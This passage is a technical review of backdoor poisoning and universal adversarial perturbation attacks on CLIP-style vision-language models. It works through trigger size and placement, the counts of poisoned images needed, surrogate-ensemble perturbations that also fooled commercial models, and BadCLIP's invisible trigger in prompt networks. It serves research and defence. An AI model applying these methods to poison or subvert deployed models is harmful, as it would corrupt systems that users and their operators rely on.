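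Adding more poisoned images helped the corner patch only marginally but greatly improved the randomly placed patch, which overtook it at about 300 images. Carlini and Terzis call the gain "orders of magnitude", but that can't refer to the z-score, because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, which caps the score at about 6.6 for a model like the one above. The randomly placed patch also worked equally well wherever it appeared at test time. The corner patch became less effective when it moved, much like the square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photos that failed after a shift of two or three pixels.

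Random placement fails when there are few poisoned examples because they cover too few of the possible positions. A patch 16 pixels wide fits into a photo of this size in 43,681 positions (209 × 209), and 75 examples cover hardly any of them. The encoder therefore has to learn to recognise the checkerboard regardless of its position and surroundings, and below some number of examples it doesn't learn this at all.

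It is less clear why random placement then does better, even against a corner patch tested in its own corner, and Carlini and Terzis call the result surprising. One possibility is that a fixed position lets the encoder rely on how the checkerboard meets the edge of the frame. Once that is enough to match the poisoned captions, training would do little to strengthen the response. The main result of 50% comes from a patch in a fixed corner, with close to the number of poisoned images at which random placement becomes the better choice. An attacker with 1,000 poisoned images would do better to place the patches at random.

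Even a small patch can work. With 75 poisoned images, a 2 × 2 patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch began to work, although it covers 16 of the photo's 50,176 pixels. Success rose with patch size up to 16 × 16, about half a percent of the area, then levelled off, perhaps declining slightly at 32 × 32. The checkerboard pattern is arbitrary, and later attacks optimise the patch's pixels instead.

### The number of poisoned images, not their share

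An ablation by Carlini and Terzis suggests that the poisoning rate, which their paper and nearly all others on poisoning quote, may be the wrong quantity. They kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the dataset size from 50,000 pairs to three million. The poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the attack's strength stayed practically the same. With 75 poisoned images, the attack also held steady up to a million pairs, then weakened at two and three million.

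If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the dataset, larger datasets offer much less protection than one would infer from the percentages. An attacker might then succeed by poisoning far less than 0.01% of a web-scale dataset.

But the curve for 75 images shows that dilution eventually weakens the attack, and the largest dataset tested had three million pairs. Carlini and Terzis's results for targeted poisoning also suggest that poisoning is less effective in larger datasets. Three poisoned images in three million succeeded 40% of the time, while fifteen in a different dataset of fifteen million, the same poisoning rate, succeeded only 20% of the time.

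Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor. One with five million did only sometimes, with z-scores as far apart as 0.3 and 5.4. At 30 million parameters, every score fell between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so the capacity that helps a model learn rare but real regularities seems to help it learn the patch. All of these models are small because Carlini and Terzis could shrink their set-up but lacked the resources to enlarge it.

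### Does the trigger replace the picture or blend into it?

Some contrastive learning methods, such as SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, use images without text. They train an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of a photo, such as two different crops. Attackers who can only add images to such a dataset have no captions to swap, so they usually put the trigger on photos that already show the target class and rely on training to connect the two.

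Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that in these image-only models the trigger becomes entangled with the ordinary features of the target class. They measured this with an entanglement ratio, which is the share of triggered images among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images in a mixed pool of embeddings. For a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100, around 31% of the neighbours carried the trigger, and about the same share were clean target-class images. In ordinary classifiers with a backdoor, triggered images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any unrelated class, even though the classifier gave the triggered images the target's label.

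The proposed explanation is that a poisoned photo has to do two things at once. Its trigger links it to the other poisoned photos, and its ordinary content links it to the target class. If the trigger is too weak, the first link fails. If it is too strong, it drowns out the content and the second link fails. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the width of a square patch on small photos, with these success rates:

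| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In ordinary classifiers the success rate rose quickly with patch size and stayed near 100%.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why a fixed trigger struggles without captions. Image-only training pulls together two versions of one photo, which can attach the trigger to the target, but it also pushes different photos apart, including those with the same trigger. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a fixed patch in 1% of the training images gave success rates of only 6% to 14%, depending on the training method. Sun and colleagues reached at least 96% by optimising the trigger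 against a simulated training run.

Neither mechanism transfers directly to CLIP. Li and colleagues studied only images and left multimodal models to future work. In CLIP, the swapped caption already links the patch to the target, so the link doesn't have to come from the photo's own content. CLIP's loss also compares images only with captions, never with other images, so no term in it directly pushes two patched photos apart. These differences probably explain much of why poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for Carlini and Terzis. They also suggest that a trigger should override the picture more easily in CLIP, and measurements by Bansal and colleagues indicate that it does override it. The slight decline that Carlini and Terzis saw with their largest patch is weak evidence of a similar trade-off, since that patch was only a seventh of the photo's width.

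Studies of the encoder's internals mostly fit this picture. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which covers pretrained vision encoders, reports that a working trigger takes nearly all of the encoder's attention. When a disturbance to the image disables the trigger, attention returns to the ordinary content.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the image's representation into contributions from individual components. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, which pass information between parts of the image, and mostly those in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected the multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position, in several late layers. This division makes sense because a patch's signal has to travel from one spot to the final embedding, while a global pattern is already present everywhere.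 Some heads in the last layer kept their normal roles, such as responding to colour or location.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor and also found the largest changes late in the network. With the patch present, two heads in the 20th and 23rd layers responded to entirely different concepts than before.

The strongest evidence against a deep entanglement in CLIP comes from Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They took a backdoored model with parameters $\theta_b$, trained it a little further on triggered examples alone to get $\theta_{b+t}$, and then moved the original parameters in the opposite direction:

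$$\hat{\theta}=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities depended on the same parameter changes, this subtraction should damage both. For a patch backdoor in a full CLIP model, it reduced the ASR from 84.48% to 0.38%, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.69% to 59.28%. A direction computed from an ImageNet model also removed most of the backdoor from a model trained on another dataset, where the same sort of patch led to a different target, so the direction seems to capture the response to the patch more than the link to any particular class.

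Li and colleagues had found nearly the reverse when they pruned image-only encoders by removing the neurons that clean images activated least. The attack's success rate and the clean accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost all of the neurons had been removed. But a different pruning rule, which removed channels unusually sensitive to small changes in their input, cut the success rate to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%. Features that overlap in the embedding space can therefore still depend on parts of the network that the right method can separate.

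Abdelraheem and colleagues also started from clean, pretrained CLIP models and added the backdoor by fine-tuning. A backdoor learned separately may well be easier to subtract than one learned with everything else during pretraining, as in Carlini and Terzis's models.

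## Universal image perturbations that need no poisoning

All the attacks described so far train a model to respond to a trigger. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and search for a change to the image that already has the desired effect. A single small change that misleads the model on many images is called a universal adversarial perturbation. It works much like a universal trigger, but it isn't a backdoor because nobody trained the model to respond to it.

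The search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are sample images, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the attack succeeds. The condition on the right means no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is 12/255, or 12 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

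*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of the loss. The untargeted loss is $r(x_i+\delta,x_i)$, the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings with and without the perturbation. Lowering it moves the image's embedding away from the original, in any direction. The targeted loss is $-s(x_i+\delta,t^{*})$, which pulls the image towards a text $t^{*}$ that the attacker chooses.

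### Why one perturbation can work on many images

For a small change, the similarity between image $x_i$ and the target text rises by roughly $\delta\cdot h_i$. The vector $h_i$, called the gradient, lists how strongly each colour value affects the similarity. The average gain is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\cdot h_i=\delta\cdot\bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the gradients. Whatever is peculiar to one photo mostly cancels out in this mean, leaving what many photos have in common. If they had nothing in common, $\bar{h}$ would be close to zero and the search would get nowhere.

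The best choice within the limit is to move every colour value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $\bar{h}$. The average gain is then $\epsilon\sum_j|\bar{h}_j|$. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 colour values, so tiny effects add up. In the earlier example, raising the "banana" similarity by 0.08 was enough to change the answer. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a limit of 12/255, an average $|\bar{h}_j|$ of about 0.00001 would produce that increase. The approximation holds only for small changes, so real attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradients each time.

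The same cancellation happens in embedding space. A perturbation that moves one photo towards the target and the next one away from it gains nothing on average, so the search favours perturbations that shift many embeddings in roughly the same direction. (A good average can still come from large gains on some photos and none on others.)

An untargeted perturbation seems to move photos in a shared direction, even though its loss would allow each photo to move in a different one. When Huang and colleagues added an untargeted perturbation to the small photos of CIFAR-100, one of OpenAI's CLIP models labelled 99.2% of them "ray". It labelled 76.0% of German traffic signs as a warning of ice. Three cheese dishes accounted for 43.7% of the answers on a set of food photos, and "cheese factory" was the most common answer on a set of scenes. The answers on ImageNet were more scattered, with "jay"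 the most common at 18.0%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that untargeted perturbations don't consistently steer the model towards one class. This is true across datasets, but the results within a dataset are what one would expect if the perturbation pushed most images in the same direction and the user's list of classes determined which name was nearest. To people, the noise looks like buildings with scraps of nonsense text.

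### Many surrogate models instead of one

An attacker who can't see the victim's model has to optimise the perturbation on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it transfers. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, argued that earlier methods did poorly on image-text models because they ignored the text. Their method, C-PGC, trains a generator network to turn fixed noise into a perturbation, and it turns CLIP's own loss upside down:

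$$\mathcal{L}=\log\frac{\sum_j e^{s(x+\delta,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x+\delta,t_j)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(x+\delta,t'_k)/\tau}}$$

The $t_j$ are the image's real captions, and the $t'_k$ are captions chosen because their embeddings are far from the image's. Lowering this loss makes the image match the wrong captions more closely than the real ones. A second term pushes the image's embedding away from its original value, and a parallel generator finds a word to substitute into captions.

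X-Transfer keeps the simple loss and uses more surrogates. Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step would be expensive, so it chooses a few each time, namely those with the highest scores on

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of encoder $i$'s loss, $n_i$ is how often the search has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. A high $R_i$ means that the perturbation doesn't yet fool the encoder. The second term favours encoders that the search has rarely tried.

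Huang and colleagues tested the result on nine CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates. They wanted one perturbation to transfer in four ways:

- across data, to other images from the same dataset;
- across domains, to other datasets;
- across models, to encoders the attacker has never used;
- across tasks, from classification to retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images.

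The table compares untargeted attack success under a perturbation limit of 12/255. ETU comes from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024). Meta-UAP is a method for ordinary classifiers. For methods with several versions, the table shows the version with the best average.

| Method | Average over eight datasets | ImageNet | Finding the right caption |
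|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-UAP | 50.8% | 30.9% | 42.5% |
| ETU | 49.8% | 34.1% | 40.2% |
| C-PGC | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| X-Transfer's loss, 1 surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, 32 surrogates | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, 64 surrogates | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

With one surrogate, the simple loss does about as well on average as C-PGC, which casts doubt on Fang and colleagues' explanation, though the test altered only images, so C-PGC couldn't benefit from its word substitution. The main gain comes from using many surrogates. Choosing among the 16 encoders at random gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points less than using the selection rule, which Huang and colleagues credit for the gain. More surrogates don't help every loss. With the same 16 encoders, ETU's loss gave just 48.2%.

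The perturbation also transferred to other tasks, but unevenly. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which describe images in words, use the same CLIP image encoder. With 64 surrogates, the perturbation lowered OpenFlamingo's captioning score by 53.3% and LLaVA's by 29.6%, so the language model evidently makes a difference.

### Causing an error and causing a particular error

The percentages in that table are not attack success rates in the sense used for backdoors. They measure the relative loss of performance:

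$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{adv}}$ are the model's scores without and with the perturbation. If accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, the attack scores 75%, whatever the wrong answers are. The measure also has an awkward ceiling. A perturbation that turns every CIFAR-10 photo into a "ship" leaves accuracy at 10%, because a tenth of the photos do show ships. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, the attack then scores only 89%.

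For targeted attacks, Huang and colleagues added the attacker's text to the list of classes and counted how often the model ranked it first. One of their ten targets was "A great white shark flying over a bridge". With 64 surrogates, the ASR was 100% on CIFAR-10 but 57.2% on ImageNet, where the target text had to outrank a thousand classes. The average over the eight datasets was 80.4%, higher than the untargeted 75.6% even though hitting a particular target is harder, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

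Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single public CLIP model to attack ordinary image classifiers. Their method, UnivIntruder, compares directions in embedding space instead of positions:

$$D_x=f(x+\delta)-f(x)\qquad D_c=g(t_c)-g(t_y)$$

$D_x$ is the shift that the perturbation causes in the image's embedding, and $D_c$ is the shift from the text embedding of the image's own class $y$ to that of class $c$. The loss is lower when $D_x$ is closer in direction to the target's $D_{y^{*}}$ than to the $D_c$ of any other class. Subtracting the original image embedding keeps quirks of the attacker's sample photos, such as a blue tint, from influencing the perturbation.

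Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the ASR on ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet. It fell from 77.60% to 66.83% without the directions, and to 20.41% when the loss ignored the rival classes. The second drop fits the condition for success in zero-shot classification, where the image must be closer to the target than to any other class. Removing the random rotations, shifts and similar disturbances from the search lowered the ASR most, to 2.43%.

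One perturbation targeting "hen" had an average ASR of 67.14% on 23 ImageNet classifiers, and "hen" was among the top five answers for 95.43% of images. The ASR depended heavily on the target, as it did for the poisoned classifiers of Lin and colleagues. Averaged over seven families of classifier, it was 69.7% for "hen" and 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by features, such as colour, that noise can't easily imitate.

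They also submitted 100 perturbed photos to commercial vision-language models of the time. The reported success rates were 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. These figures include answers that named both the hen and the photo's real subject. Answers that named only the hen made up 52%, 34% and 16%, respectively.

### What the attacker has to change

A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data or the model, and later add the trigger to an image. An attacker with a universal perturbation only has to add it to an image. Huang and colleagues call their targeted version a "test-time backdoor trigger", which describes its use well, though it involves no backdoor. Cleaning the training data doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack doesn't rely on tampering with that data.

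An attack without poisoning needs a larger change to the image. Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard covered half a percent of the photo and could be any pattern, because the model learned to respond to it during training. A universal perturbation has to exploit what the model already responds to, and usually alters the whole picture. UnivIntruder's main results use a limit of 32/255, an eighth of the full colour range. Halving the limit reduced the average ASR for "hen" from 69.7% to 30.4%. Ten volunteers judged nearly all the images perturbed at 16/255 to be normal, but found about a third abnormal at 32/255.

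Visible patches can also work without poisoning. Huang and colleagues' untargeted patch scored 96.0% on average with 64 surrogates, up from 49.9% with 16. However, they penalised patch size only a third as heavily in the larger search, so the gain may have come from a bigger patch. The patch also scored about 96% on two CLIP encoders trained to resist faint noise, where the noise version scored only 13.4% and 6.6%.

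Perturbations transfer better to other models than backdoors do. A planted checkerboard works only on models trained on the poisoned data or built from such a model. One perturbation can fool encoders with different designs and training data, although the 64 surrogates included a close relative of one of the nine "unseen" victims, an EVA-CLIP model trained on the same dataset. Backdoors are more dependable on the model they were made for. The patch in Bansal and colleagues' poisoned CLIP had an ASR of 99.94% on ImageNet, compared with 57.2% for X-Transfer's targeted noise.

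### The same trigger on an untouched model

Because of perturbations of this kind, clean accuracy and attack success rate alone can't show that a model has a backdoor. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet classifier that nobody had tampered with had a clean accuracy of 71.1% and returned "hen" for 0.2% of ordinary photos. With the perturbation added, it returned "hen" for 79.1%.

An experiment with an optimised trigger therefore needs a control, which is to apply the same trigger to the same images on a clean model:

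$$\text{effect of the tampering}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tampered}}(\delta)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(\delta)$$

If a trigger succeeds on 95% of images in the tampered model and 70% in the clean one, the tampering added only 25 percentage points. The attack is just as dangerous, but most of the danger existed before the tampering. For an arbitrary checkerboard, the success rate on the clean model should be close to the rate at which that model returns the target without the trigger. For a trigger optimised against CLIP's embeddings, the clean model's success rate could take almost any value.

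The clean model used as a control should match the tampered one as closely as possible. When Xu and colleagues targeted "road" on CIFAR-100, the same method had an ASR of 14.6% on ResNets and 93.1% on vision transformers, so a control with a different architecture could be badly misleading. If the attacker started from a public checkpoint, that checkpoint is the obvious choice. The control is especially important when an attacker trains the trigger and part of the model together, as Bai and colleagues do in their BadCLIP. Defenders who search a suspect model for triggers must also tell natural ones from planted ones.

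Some attacks combine universal perturbations with poisoning. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that strengthening a weakness a model already has is easier than creating a new one. Its CLIP-UAP is a universal perturbation optimised to make a clean CLIP model choose the target class. The attacker then uses this perturbation as the trigger in poisoned training data for an ordinary classifier. The attacker optimises it on CLIP because they can't see the victim's full dataset and so can't train a model on it.

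They also tried a trigger with no target, CLIP-CFA. Its loss makes triggered images similar to one another and different from their clean originals:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{r(x+\delta,\,x_1+\delta)}{r(x+\delta,\,x)}$$

where $x$ and $x_1$ are two different photos. This asks directly for the shared direction that averaging otherwise only favours. In one test on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 87.8% for a BadNets patch, 98.4% for CLIP-UAP and 98.8% for CLIP-CFA.

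CLIP-UAP might push even a clean classifier some way towards the target, so part of its 98.4% could be unrelated to the poisoning. CLIP-CFA contains no information about the target, so there is no particular reason it would push a clean classifier towards that class, and nearly all of its 98.8% must come from the poisoned training. Since CLIP-CFA did just as well, the advantage of an optimised trigger in this test probably came less from pushing images towards the target before any poisoning than from giving the classifier a strong, consistent feature to learn.

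## A faint trigger trained together with CLIP's prompts

The CLIP-UAP and CLIP-CFA triggers were finished before the victim's training began, so the attacker could not be sure that the victim's model would learn to respond to them. An attacker who does the training can adjust the trigger and the model together. The clearest example is Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP, in which the attacker supplies learned prompts for CLIP and leaves both of OpenAI's encoders unchanged. The trigger is noise too faint to see, and the backdoor is in the small network that produces the prompts.

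### Prompts that change with the image

The network comes from an ordinary form of prompt learning. An earlier form, CoOp, uses the same learned context vectors for every image. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested CoOp on 11 datasets, training on half of the classes in each and testing on both halves. The vectors overfitted to the class names used in training. Accuracy averaged 82.7% on those classes but only 63.2% on the others, where hand-written prompts reached 74.2%.

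Their remedy, CoCoOp, makes the vectors depend on the image. A small network $h_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, reads the image's embedding and returns one vector, which CoCoOp adds to each of the $M$ context vectors:

$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(f(x))$$

The prompt for class $c$ is then $t_c(x)=[v_1(x),\dots,v_M(x),c]$, with the class name at the end. Accuracy on the new classes rose to 71.7%. The method is slower because the text encoder has to process the whole class list again for every image.

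With prompts of this kind, a trigger in the photo changes both sides of the comparison:

$$s(x+\delta,\,t_c(x+\delta))=\frac{f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_c(x+\delta))}{\|f(x+\delta)\|\,\|g(t_c(x+\delta))\|}$$

The trigger $\delta$ changes the image's embedding, which changes the context the network produces, and the frozen text encoder then produces a different embedding for every class on the list. The network cannot single out the target, because the class names aren't part of its input and it produces the same context for all of them. The attacker therefore needs a context that makes the target's text embedding the closest match to the image's embedding. Such a context can exist because the text encoder isn't linear, so the same change of context can move the embeddings of "cat" and "car" by different amounts.

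### Training the trigger and the network at once

Bai and colleagues train the trigger and the prompt network on two losses. The first is low when triggered images go to the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(y^{*}\mid x+\delta)\right]$$

The second is low when clean images keep their true labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cle}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

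$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images, and $p$ is the zero-shot probability from the first section, computed with the image-dependent prompts. The whole problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}(\theta,\delta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cle}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon$$

The first loss doesn't include the true label $y$. A single $\delta$ has to move every image to the target, so the loss directly optimizes for a universal trigger. This is nearly the same search as for a universal adversarial perturbation. The one large difference is that the model can now adapt to the noise.

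Because of that difference, the attack needs little noise. The main experiments allow each colour value to change by at most 4 steps out of 255, compared with 12 for X-Transfer and 32 for UnivIntruder. When Bai and colleagues tightened the limit to a single step, the results hardly changed, and the attack began to weaken only below that.

Training the trigger and the prompt network together from the start gave a worse solution, and Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the two losses conflict. They therefore begin with a warm-up that optimises only the trigger, leaving the prompt network at its random starting values, and then train both together. Because the prompt network is still untrained during the warm-up, the trigger can learn only what works through CLIP's frozen weights.

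The warm-up affects clean accuracy more than it affects the attack. With it, the average ASR fell from 99.64% to 99.52% on images from the training classes and rose from 98.43% to 99.02% on images from other classes. Clean accuracy rose from 78.10% to 79.55% on the training classes and from 67.80% to 69.86% on the others. Bai and colleagues say only that the warm-up may provide a good starting point. One possible reason is that when the trigger already has some effect, the network has to contribute less to the attack and can stay closer to what an honest provider would have trained.

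### Results on new classes and new datasets

Bai and colleagues tested on the same 11 datasets as Zhou and colleagues, which include images of everyday objects, pets, cars, aircraft, food, textures, satellite views and human actions. They again trained on half of the classes in each dataset, with 16 images per class, and left the other half unseen. They also trained on ImageNet and applied the finished prompts and trigger to the ten other datasets and to four variants of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches.

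| Test images | Clean accuracy, hand-written prompts | Clean accuracy, CoCoOp | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen classes | 69.34% | 80.47% | 79.55% | 99.52% |
| Unseen classes | 74.22% | 71.69% | 69.86% | 99.02% |
| Ten other datasets | 65.02% | 65.74% | 65.31% | 99.98% |
| Four ImageNet variants | 57.18% | 59.91% | 59.35% | 99.92% |

(The paper prints 55.96% for hand-written prompts in the last row, but its four figures average 57.18%.)

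In Bai and colleagues' transfer tests, "unseen" describes the photos and the competing class names, but the target is always a class from the attacker's training set. For prompts trained on ImageNet, the target is the first class, the tench, a fish. An ASR of 100% on food photos thus means the model labels every triggered dish "tench" when that name is one of the options. A customer whose list contains only foods would not get this answer, and the results don't show what the trigger would do instead. Although the trigger is universal over images, the attacker still has to guess one name that the customer will use.

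The attack did better on other datasets than on unseen classes of the same dataset, probably largely because of the amount of training data. The satellite dataset has ten classes, so training on half of them at 16 images each used 80 photos, and the ASR on the other five classes was 97.73%. Prompts trained on all of ImageNet used 16,000 photos from a thousand classes, and with these the ASR on satellite photos was 100%. The target class also has far fewer alternatives to outscore among the ten satellite classes than among ImageNet's thousand.

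Jindal and colleagues repeated the attack on ten of the 11 datasets and got an average ASR of 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones. The largest differences from the original were on unseen aircraft (91.72% against 99.43%) and unseen textures (90.16% against 96.93%). The average was still near-perfect, but the results were a little more uneven than the original ones.

A customer who tested the backdoored prompts on the classes they had asked for would find them ten points more accurate than hand-written prompts, and only about one point less accurate than prompts from ordinary CoCoOp training. Unseen pet breeds were a conspicuous exception to the averages, with clean accuracy of 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for CoCoOp and 97.26% for hand-written prompts. A drop of 13 points might make someone suspicious, though it wouldn't point to a backdoor in particular. When Jindal and colleagues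 repeated the experiment, the drop was about four points.

The attack needs very little data. With one training image per class instead of 16, the ASR (a harmonic mean over seen and unseen classes) was still 98.01% for cars and 94.77% for human actions, though it fell to 88.25% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. Bai and colleagues compare the attack with BadEncoder, a 2022 attack that retrains CLIP's image encoder. On a ten-class dataset, BadEncoder had an ASR of 99.96% with 50,000 additional images but only 17.39% with 1,000. The prompt attack reached 98.57% with no additional images. It trains far fewer parameters and uses what the encoders have already learned.

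### Prompts that cannot react to the trigger

To find out whether the changing prompts matter, Bai and colleagues ran the same attack with fixed ones. As in CoOp, the context vectors are learned but then stay the same for every image, so the trigger can't affect the text embeddings. Averaged over the 11 datasets, the results were:

| Prompts | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, unseen |
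|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
| Image-dependent | 79.55% | 99.52% | 69.86% | 99.02% |

With fixed prompts instead of the prompt network, the backdoor works nearly as well on classes used in training but almost disappears on unseen classes. Bai and colleagues would have missed most of the prompt network's effect if they had tested only the training classes.

The gap between an image's true class and the target helps explain the failure. With fixed prompts, each class has one text embedding, used for both clean and triggered images. Making the target's text embedding similar to every image's embedding would ruin clean accuracy, so the faint noise alone has to move the image's embedding from its true class to the target. During training, the attacker can choose context vectors that arrange the seen classes' text embeddings so that this small shift is enough.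 Training does not arrange the embeddings of other class names this way, so the same shift is too small for them.

This explanation is an inference from the objective. When the experiment tests unseen classes, both the photos and the names on the list are new. Testing photos from unseen classes against the seen names would separate the two effects. If the explanation is right, the fixed-prompt attack should mostly recover in that test.

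Image-dependent prompts also generalise better on clean images, where they raise accuracy on unseen classes by about seven points. This general advantage may help the backdoor too, but it seems unlikely to explain an ASR difference of almost 97 points. The backdoor probably depends on the changing prompts in some more specific way.

Jindal and colleagues supply a useful comparison from the other direction. They kept the prompt network and replaced the jointly trained noise with triggers from older attacks, adding each to 10% of the training images. These are the averages over ten datasets:

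| Trigger | Size of the change | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' noise | at most 4/255 | 99.04% | 96.70% |
| Blended pattern | 40/255 or more | 99.73% | 97.65% |
| WaNet | a slight warp of the picture | 92.52% | 81.64% |
| Sparse noise (SIBA) | at most 8/255, on 3% of pixels | 66.30% | 52.18% |

A fixed pattern that nobody optimised works as well on unseen classes as the trained noise, as long as it is at least ten times as strong. Joint optimisation is therefore not what makes the trigger universal in this setting. The prompt network does that, and joint optimisation allows the trigger to be invisible. (Even this isn't a strict requirement. WaNet's warp is hard to see and was not trained with the network, and it worked on four out of five unseen images, although on satellite photos the figure was only 44%.)

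Jindal and colleagues attribute SIBA's poor result to the small number of altered pixels, which gives the network too weak a signal. This suggests that the trigger mainly needs to be recognisable in the image's embedding, and that resembling the target is secondary. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Bai and colleagues' first loss applies the trigger to every training image and the other attacks used a tenth of them.

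### Where the trigger does its work

Bai and colleagues attribute their results to the image side and the text side working together. Their main evidence is a plot of cosine similarities between images and the target's text. They separately vary whether the trigger is present in the image used to compute the embedding and in the image given to the prompt network, which gives four combinations. The average similarity is highest when the trigger is present in both.

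This fits the explanation, but the prediction also depends on the image's similarity to the other classes. A context that moved every class's text closer to the image would raise the plotted values too, without changing the ranking of the classes. The plot would be more convincing if it showed the target's margin over the most similar other class, or the ASR for each of the four combinations. Xiang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the trigger without the attacker's prompts succeeded no more often than chance, so the shift on the image side isn't sufficient. Neither experiment shows how often the changed text embeddings would be enough with an untouched image embedding.

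The second piece of evidence is a plot of image embeddings made with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a page and tries to keep close neighbours together. In most backdoored classifiers, triggered images form one cluster, much as they did in Carlini and Terzis's poisoned CLIP models. Here, triggered photos from ten ImageNet classes still grouped by what they showed. Bai and colleagues take this as an indirect sign that the prompts contribute greatly to the misclassification.

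The map is indirect evidence because if the noise moved all images by the same amount in the same direction, the groups would stay just as separate, and the shift could still have favoured the target. The map does show that the trigger doesn't erase the picture's content from the image embedding, at least for those ten classes.

Jindal and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about detecting such backdoors, examined what happens inside the prompt network by plotting the image embeddings and the network's outputs for clean and triggered photos. The image embeddings largely overlapped, but the outputs for triggered photos formed a single tight cluster. They also found that the trigger moved the target's text embedding substantially in a backdoored model but negligibly in a clean one.

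The first two observations are probably compatible because the plot reduces the 512-dimensional image embedding to two dimensions. The trigger can shift the embedding slightly but consistently in directions the plot does not show, and the network can be trained to detect that shift. Some difference between triggered and clean embeddings must exist for the network to treat them differently, since the image embedding is its only input. Jindal and colleagues describe the network as amplifying a tiny change in the image embedding into a large change in the text embeddings.

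The collapse also changes the picture of how the attack works. Image-dependent prompts are supposed to be different for every photo. For triggered photos they become practically the same, so the trigger in effect turns CoCoOp back into a method with fixed prompts, but with a second set of them that clean images never meet. Let $w_c^{*}$ be the text embedding of class $c$ under this second set, scaled to length one. Split the triggered image's embedding, scaled in the same way, into the average $\mu$ over all triggered images and a remainder $r(x)$ that belongs to the particular photo. The target beats class $c$ when

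$$\mu\cdot(w_{y^{*}}^{*}-w_c^{*})\;>\;r(x)\cdot(w_c^{*}-w_{y^{*}}^{*})$$

The left side is the target's advantage, which is the same for every photo. The right side is how strongly the photo's own content supports class $c$. If the advantage is 0.10 and a photo of a dog supports "dog" by 0.06, the target scores 0.04 higher than "dog", even though the dog is still fully represented in the image embedding. The target can score highest on every photo while the photos remain as different from one another as before, provided that none supports its true class by more than the advantage.

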